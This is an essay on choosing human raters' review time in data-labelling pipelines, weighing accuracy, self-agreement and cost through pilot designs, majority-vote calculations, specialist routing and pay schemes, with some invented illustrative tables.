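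The published summary of the study doesn't report how long each judgment took or whether researchers would make the same choice again. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that reading and discussion took about 10 minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Researchers revised their scores after hearing each other's arguments, so the revised scores can't measure self-agreement. Measuring it would take a retest, perhaps with half of the researchers spending 10 minutes per proposal and the other half an hour. If some of the proposals later received funding, their results would be at least a rough check on whether the extra time had led to better choices.

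## Choosing review time for a label pipeline

Labelling projects seem to give little thought to how long raters should spend on each item. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Their list of decisions that affect quality includes the wording of the guidelines and how raters are paid, but not the time per item.

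Eight of the ten interviewees checked whether a sample of labels seemed right, seven calculated agreement between raters, and four compared labels with reference answers. Very few had measured self-agreement, and one didn't know of anyone who did. Several knew that raters can agree and still be wrong, but pursued high agreement because outsiders expect it. All ten held research roles in North America, so commercial pipelines may work differently.

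When a published pipeline has a time rule, the rule can be very crude. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) describes a dataset about how long things last, for which crowdworkers had to spend at least 5 seconds on each task. The project collected five labels per task and filtered out unreliable ones until alpha reached 0.6. Because the project filtered for agreement, the final alpha is weak evidence of quality.

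A more deliberate procedure has six steps. It is untested as a whole, and the support for each step varies.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Decide what the label should capture | Inferred from the different effects of time on facts, opinions and tastes |
| Run a pilot that varies the time | Random assignment is a well-tested method, but its use for setting labelling times is inferred |
| Compare more time with other uses of the money | Tested for search results, translation and fact-checking, inferred for other labels |
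| Decide how many ratings each item needs | Tested in simulations based on real ratings |
| Give some items a longer review | Tested for routing by an AI's confidence, inferred for stakes and inconsistency |
| Pay for time and keep every label | Mostly inferred |

### Decide what the label should capture

Suppose a chatbot recommends a pension. A rater could check whether it states the fees correctly, give a first impression from skimming the reply, or think carefully about whether a chatbot should give such advice at all. If the form only asks whether the reply is "good", raters will answer different questions, and no single time allowance will suit all of them.

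If a label records a checkable fact, the organiser should pay for more review time as long as the gain in accuracy justifies the cost. If it records a first impression, raters should have about as long as real users would take, and the organiser should keep their first answer. If it records a considered view, the evidence on opinions suggests that two judgments on different days are more useful than one long session.

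Extra time also can't fix every bad label. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes: raters don't follow the instructions, the instructions are unclear, the item lacks necessary information, the answer depends on personal values, or the wrong people are doing the rating. Extra time is an obvious remedy only for raters' mistakes, and perhaps for missing information if raters can look it up. If a project wants the preferences of new parents but its raters are students, giving them longer to think won't provide those preferences.

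### Run a pilot

Published times are no substitute for a pilot. The 25 to 30 seconds that gave Maddalena and colleagues their best results, for example, applied to particular documents and raters. A pilot could work like this:

1. Sort the items into types that may need different amounts of time.
2. Choose three or four time conditions, including one in which raters work at their own pace. Use minimum times for the longer conditions, because raters who can leave early usually do.
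3. Randomly assign raters to the conditions, and keep late answers.
4. For every type with checkable answers, include items that experts have labelled without hurrying.
5. Two weeks later, have the raters judge some of the same items again under the same condition.
6. Record the time raters actually used, and calculate the cost of each label.

The results below are invented. In this example, raters earn $18 an hour, or 30 cents a minute. They check two kinds of claims in chatbot replies, those that an attached document can settle and those that require specialist knowledge. They also judge which of two replies has the better style.

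| Condition | Cost per label | Document claims: accuracy, self-agreement | Specialist claims: accuracy, self-agreement | Style: self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second limit | $0.15 | 62%, 58% | 70%, 70% | 68% |
| Own pace (1 minute) | $0.30 | 75%, 66% | 75%, 78% | 70% |
| At least 3 minutes | $0.90 | 90%, 84% | 80%, 88% | 71% |
| At least 6 minutes | $1.80 | 92%, 87% | 81%, 92% | 71% |

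With six minutes of review, self-agreement on the specialist claims rises from 78% to 92%, but accuracy rises by only 6 points, so the raters are mostly becoming more consistent about their mistakes. An organiser who looked only at self-agreement would miss this and might pay for the six minutes.

It helps to divide the extra cost of each step by the extra accuracy, which gives the price of one additional correct label.

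| Step | Document claims | Specialist claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second limit to own pace | $1.15 | $3 |
| Own pace to 3 minutes | $4 | $12 |
| 3 minutes to 6 minutes | $45 | $90 |

The organiser should stop adding review time when the next step costs more than a correct label is worth, or more than getting a correct label another way. If a wrong label does $10 of damage, three minutes of review is worth paying for on document claims but not on specialist ones. Raters agree with themselves about style almost no more often when given extra time, so if the project wants to know what users in general like, the money is better spent on additional raters.

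A small pilot can detect only large effects. With 300 independent labels in each cell, the 5-point gain on specialist claims has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 2-point loss to a 12-point gain. Reliably detecting a gain that small would take about 1,100 labels per condition. Most projects only need to learn which item types gain a lot from extra time and which hardly gain at all.

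### One slow rater or three quick ones

For the price of one three-minute label, the organiser could buy three one-minute labels and take the majority. If each rater is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance that the majority of three is right = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

When three quick raters are each 75% accurate, their majority is right 84% of the time. A single rater who takes three minutes does better on the document claims, at 90%, but reaches only 80% on the specialist claims. For the specialist claims, the three quick raters therefore seem the better purchase, because each additional correct label costs $6.40 with them and $12 with the single rater.

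But the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which may well not hold for specialist claims, because raters who lack the same knowledge tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on three-quarters of the claims and 15% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads them. Their average accuracy is still 75%, but the majority is right only 76% of the time, so the slow rater's 80% is better. The organiser can check this in the pilot by collecting three labels for each item with a known answer and counting how often the majority is right.

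Majority voting increases errors when most reviewers are wrong. If each reviewer approves a wrong answer 65% of the time, about as often as in one of the experiments on RLHF, a majority of three approves it 72% of the time and a majority of five 76%. In this case, money should first be spent on getting each reviewer's error rate below 50%.

The organiser could also require all three reviewers to approve. If their errors are independent, only 27% of wrong answers then get through. But if each reviewer rejects 10% of right answers, the three together will reject 27% of them. That may be acceptable for commands that could delete a database, but it would be a nuisance for routine replies.

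### Ask for a reason

Requiring a reason can add very little time to a labeling task. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their judgment. In another, reviewers saw the first worker's judgment and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the judgment. McDonnell and colleagues first reported the experiment in *Why Is That Relevant?* in 2016.

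| Arrangement | Working time per page | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 27 s | 65% |
| One judge with an excerpt | 29 s | 80% |
| One judge with an excerpt, then one reviewer | 55 s | 85% |
| Five judges, majority vote | 135 s | 84% |
| Five judges with excerpts, majority vote | 145 s | 92% |

The times are averages for workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, while the accuracy figures cover everyone. On these numbers, a judge and a reviewer matched five ordinary judges in less than half the time. Requiring an excerpt produced a 15-point gain, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when they scored the labels. Having to find a supporting passage probably made people read the page, or discouraged those who wanted to click and move on.

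Five independent judges who are each right 65% of the time should produce a correct majority 76% of the time, not the reported 84%. The workers voted on a four-level scale, so the wrong votes may have been split between levels, letting the right level win with only two votes. Kutlu and colleagues also report that reviewers fixed 82% of first-stage errors without adding any, but that would make the labels 96% accurate, which is the result for four reviewers, not one.

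Workers chose their own tasks, and both versions paid 5 cents, so people who expected giving an excerpt to take longer may have avoided that version. New workers also took longer at first when they had to give an excerpt. Kutlu and colleagues review other studies with less encouraging results. In one, marking supporting phrases in film reviews doubled the time per label. In another, free-text justifications improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it further.

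Required excerpts are best suited to factual questions that one passage can settle. An excerpt can show that a page is relevant, but not that the rest of the page contains nothing relevant. Requiring excerpts is also a poor fit for judgments of taste, since people who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking jams gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings.

### Buy a second look, a source or a specialist

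A second look by the same rater takes nearly as long as a first look by someone new. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had experts mark errors in translations, sometimes starting from existing marks. Re-annotation improved the ratings, including when experts revised their own. But when they started from a program's marks, they worked only 12% faster on Chinese–English translations and 2% faster on English–German.

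Rechecking ratings may be worth the time on difficult material. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), one of the raters, Emery Cooper, rechecked most of her ratings in a test set before she saw the other raters' ratings. Her average distance from the group's final average rating fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI judges' ratings during the recheck, so the improvement may have come from them rather than from extra thought. The comparison also covers only one person, whose revised ratings presumably helped determine the group's average.

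For most other material, the earlier results on averaged estimates favour a new rater.

A source document can replace much of the review time, as the short excerpts did in the experiment on news articles, but the kind of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. An organiser using such a tool should therefore probably hide its verdict, at least until the rater has answered.

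Specialists make most sense where accuracy in the pilot levels off too low. Their time is expensive, so unusable items are worth removing before anyone labels them. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) points out that flagging an error before labelling saves the cost of both labelling and review, which has already been spent if the error is flagged after review. In *MRMR* (2025), a project with expert-level questions, labelling took 10 minutes per question and validation took 4. If a 30-second screening before labelling could catch every unusable question, it would save more time than it took once more than about 1 question in 28 was unusable. That threshold would be higher if the screener also rejected good questions.

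### How many ratings an item needs

More ratings of the same item bring diminishing returns. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each extra label improved predictions in three datasets about emotion in conversations. The second extra label improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. When the aim was to cover many items, spreading a fixed budget across them beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, significantly in 14.

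*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations of how many human ratings it takes to tell which of two AI models is closer to human judgment. If models are scored on matching the majority vote, rating more items generally works better. If they are scored on matching the range of opinion, it is better to add raters for each item, often to more than 10. The usual one to five raters per item are frequently too few.

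Measuring the range of opinion on a single item takes many raters. Suppose 60% of people would call a joke offensive. The margin of error on that figure is about 43 percentage points with five raters, 19 with 25, and 10 with 100. If a project needs only the average over thousands of jokes, a large error on each is acceptable because the errors mostly cancel.

Korn and Welty say that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the organiser divides them well, but that is a favourable case. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the underlying study, found that 1,000 or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one of the scores tried, but not on all of them. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that a test of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, when the score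 was the average error. The two studies used different kinds of rating and different gaps between the models, so neither number is a general rule.

Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as independent, although one strict rater can lower the scores of hundreds of items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' behaviour across items. In one comparison, this raised the number of ratings needed for several scores from 500 to 2,500. An organiser should therefore count raters as well as ratings, and shouldn't count hidden repeats as additional opinions.

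### Should consistent raters count for more?

Once a project has measured its raters' self-agreement, it could give more weight to those with higher scores. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, tried this with six students who labelled social media posts about the war in Ukraine. After two weeks, each student relabelled 120 posts. The researchers then weighted each student's labels by self-agreement, by agreement with the other students or by an equal mix of the two, and trained two AI models on the weighted labels.

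The table shows how well the models classified posts (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect). Hard labels record only the chosen category, while soft labels also record how confident the student was.

| Weighting | BERT, hard | BERT, soft | Llama, hard | Llama, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.699 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| Self-agreement | 0.690 | 0.722 | 0.751 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with others | 0.698 | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.724 |
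| Both | 0.677 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.756 |

Weighting by self-agreement helped in three of the four columns, though only slightly in one. The researchers compared each model's best result with its unweighted hard-label result and found a significant difference for BERT but not for Llama. Picking the best of several settings makes a significant result more likely, and BERT's best result also used soft labels, while its baseline used hard ones.

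Much of BERT's gain from 0.691 to 0.740 may be chance variation between training runs, because the students' weights were so similar. Across the six students, those with higher self-agreement tended to agree less with the others, with a correlation of about −0.95 between the two scores. The scores therefore nearly cancelled in the equal mix, leaving every student's weight within about 4% of the average.

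Weighting labels by self-agreement can also penalise raters who learn. Suppose two raters each get 70 of 100 items right in March. In April, the first corrects 20 mistakes and changes nothing else, while the second repeats every answer. The first rater now has 90% accuracy and 80% self-agreement, compared with 70% and 100% for the second. Weighting by self-agreement would give more weight to the second rater's labels, even though they are less accurate.

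For checkable questions, weighting raters by their accuracy on anchor items works better. If raters' errors are independent and the two possible answers are equally likely before anyone rates the item, the best weight for a rater with accuracy *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The weight is about 1.1 for a rater who is right 75% of the time and 2.2 for one who is right 90% of the time, so one 90% rater counts exactly as much as two 75% raters. For questions with no correct answer, the organiser should check whether a rater's changed labels look like learning or drift before lowering that rater's weight.

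The same caution applies to replacing raters. Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* that a project on Chinese news raised its alpha from 0.396 to 0.465 by replacing one rater who had a low reliability score. But that score partly reflects agreement with other raters, so removing the person could be expected to raise alpha whether they were careless or the only one who was right.

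### Which items get a longer review

A routing rule saves money by giving most items a short look and spending the rest of the budget where it is likely to change the label. A reasonable rule would be:

1. Two raters independently give each item a short first pass.
2. An item gets a longer review if a wrong label would be costly, if the raters disagree or call it close, or if a rater contradicts their own label on a hidden repeat.
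3. A random sample of the remaining items gets a longer review too.
4. The longer review goes to a new person, who has the sources but doesn't see the first labels until they have answered.

For example, two raters who are each right 75% of the time will agree on 62.5% of yes-or-no items if their errors are independent. Suppose the other items go to a specialist who charges $3 per item and is right 95% of the time.

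| Method | Cost per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three quick raters, majority vote | $0.90 | 84% |
| Two quick raters, specialist if they disagree | $1.73 | 92% |
| Specialist for every item | $3.00 | 95% |

Routing costs $11 for each correct label it adds beyond the three-rater vote. Sending every item to the specialist would cost $41 for each correct label it adds beyond routing.

Even with routing, both quick raters will be wrong on about 6% of items, and nobody will notice unless those items fall into the random sample. Convincing errors are more dangerous because if each rater approves a wrong answer 65% of the time, both will approve it 42% of the time. High-stakes items should therefore get the longer review even when the first raters agree.

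If the budget can't cover every close item, specialists should review disagreements about checkable claims before those about taste, where they can only add another opinion.

Versions of this rule are already in use. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project that marked personal information in text. The project accepted two raters' work if their agreement reached a threshold, which ranged from 85% to 100% depending on the locale. Otherwise, an expert decided. The project also sent 10% to 15% of its data for quality review. The description doesn't compare this rule with others.

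The evidence for routing by an AI's confidence is better. Jain and colleagues found that combining AI and human ratings in this way worked better for fact-checking than using either alone. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested a pipeline in which an AI labelled the data, an AI critic flagged likely mistakes and people corrected them. A human budget equal to the AI's error rate wasn't quite enough, because the critic missed some mistakes. Adding a 10% buffer nearly closed the remaining gap in performance in four of six datasets and reduced it in the other two.

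If the project only needs an overall figure, such as the share of replies that are safe, it doesn't have to find the bad labels individually. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out how often to buy an expensive rating when a cheap one is available. Applied to review times, the organiser gives every item a quick label, gives a random share of them a long review, and uses the differences to correct the quick average. In the simplest case, the best share to review is:

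√(*r* × *e*/(*v* − *e*))

Here *r* is the cost of a quick label divided by that of a long review, *e* is the share of quick yes-or-no labels that a long review would change, and *v* is the variance of the long-review labels. Suppose a quick label costs a tenth as much as a long review, long reviews would change 10% of the quick labels, and half of the replies are safe, so that *v* is 0.25. The organiser should give 26% of the items a long review, which achieves the same precision for 23% less money than using long reviews alone. In this example, quick labels aren't worth buying if long reviews would change more than about 17% of them.

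### Pay and minimum times

A fixed price per item can undermine the planned review time because it rewards speed. At 30 cents an item, a rater who takes three minutes earns $6 an hour, one who takes one minute earns $18, and one who clicks through in 20 seconds earns $54. James recommends setting fair hourly rates from observed working times, avoiding excessive time limits and paying more for complex items. In *MRMR*, raters received a base rate of $7 an hour, with a quality adjustment of about 10%, and were advised to answer at most 10 questions a day.

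*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project that paid outside raters per conversation and its own staff by the hour. The researchers believe that paying per conversation encouraged quantity over quality. The staff rejected some of the outside raters' work, and 74% of the rejected conversations had an automatic warning that the rater hadn't followed the instructions on complexity. But the two groups differed in more than pay, and the staff may have preferred their own conversations, so the study can't show how much the payment method mattered.

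A minimum time is useful mainly against people who click without reading. A five-second minimum will stop some of them, but it doesn't help with an item that takes three minutes to check. Hourly pay gives raters a reason to work slowly, so the organiser still needs anchor items and hidden repeats. It is fair to tell raters that some items will come back, as Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues did, but the repeats shouldn't be easy to spot. Raters should earn the normal rate for repeats and shouldn't lose money for changing an answer, or they will learn to remember their old labels.

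Withholding pay when raters disagree is also a mistake. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated low agreement as error and rejected large amounts of work. When many raters disagree, an unclear instruction or an item that nobody could label from the information given is a more likely cause than rater error.

### Keep the first label and the revised one

A revised label should go beside the original and not replace it. The EffiARA tool already stores repeated labels in the same row as the first ones. For each judgment, the organiser should also keep:

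- the rater's identity code and the time condition
- when the rater opened the item, when they answered, and any long period of inactivity
- the version of the guidelines
- what else was on the screen, such as an AI verdict, a source or an earlier label
- the rater's confidence and reason, if the task asked for them
- whether the judgment was a first look, a hidden repeat or a deliberate revision

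It is easy to record each original and revised label, along with its date, the guideline version and any other labels the rater had seen, but often impossible to reconstruct this information later. If a rater changes a label from "safe" to "unsafe" after seeing a colleague's answer, the change is weak evidence about that rater's self-agreement. If the rater makes the same change two weeks later without seeing either label, it is better evidence, and the guideline version shows whether the rule had changed in between. Keeping both the original and revised labels also lets someone choose later whether to train a model on first impressions or considered views.
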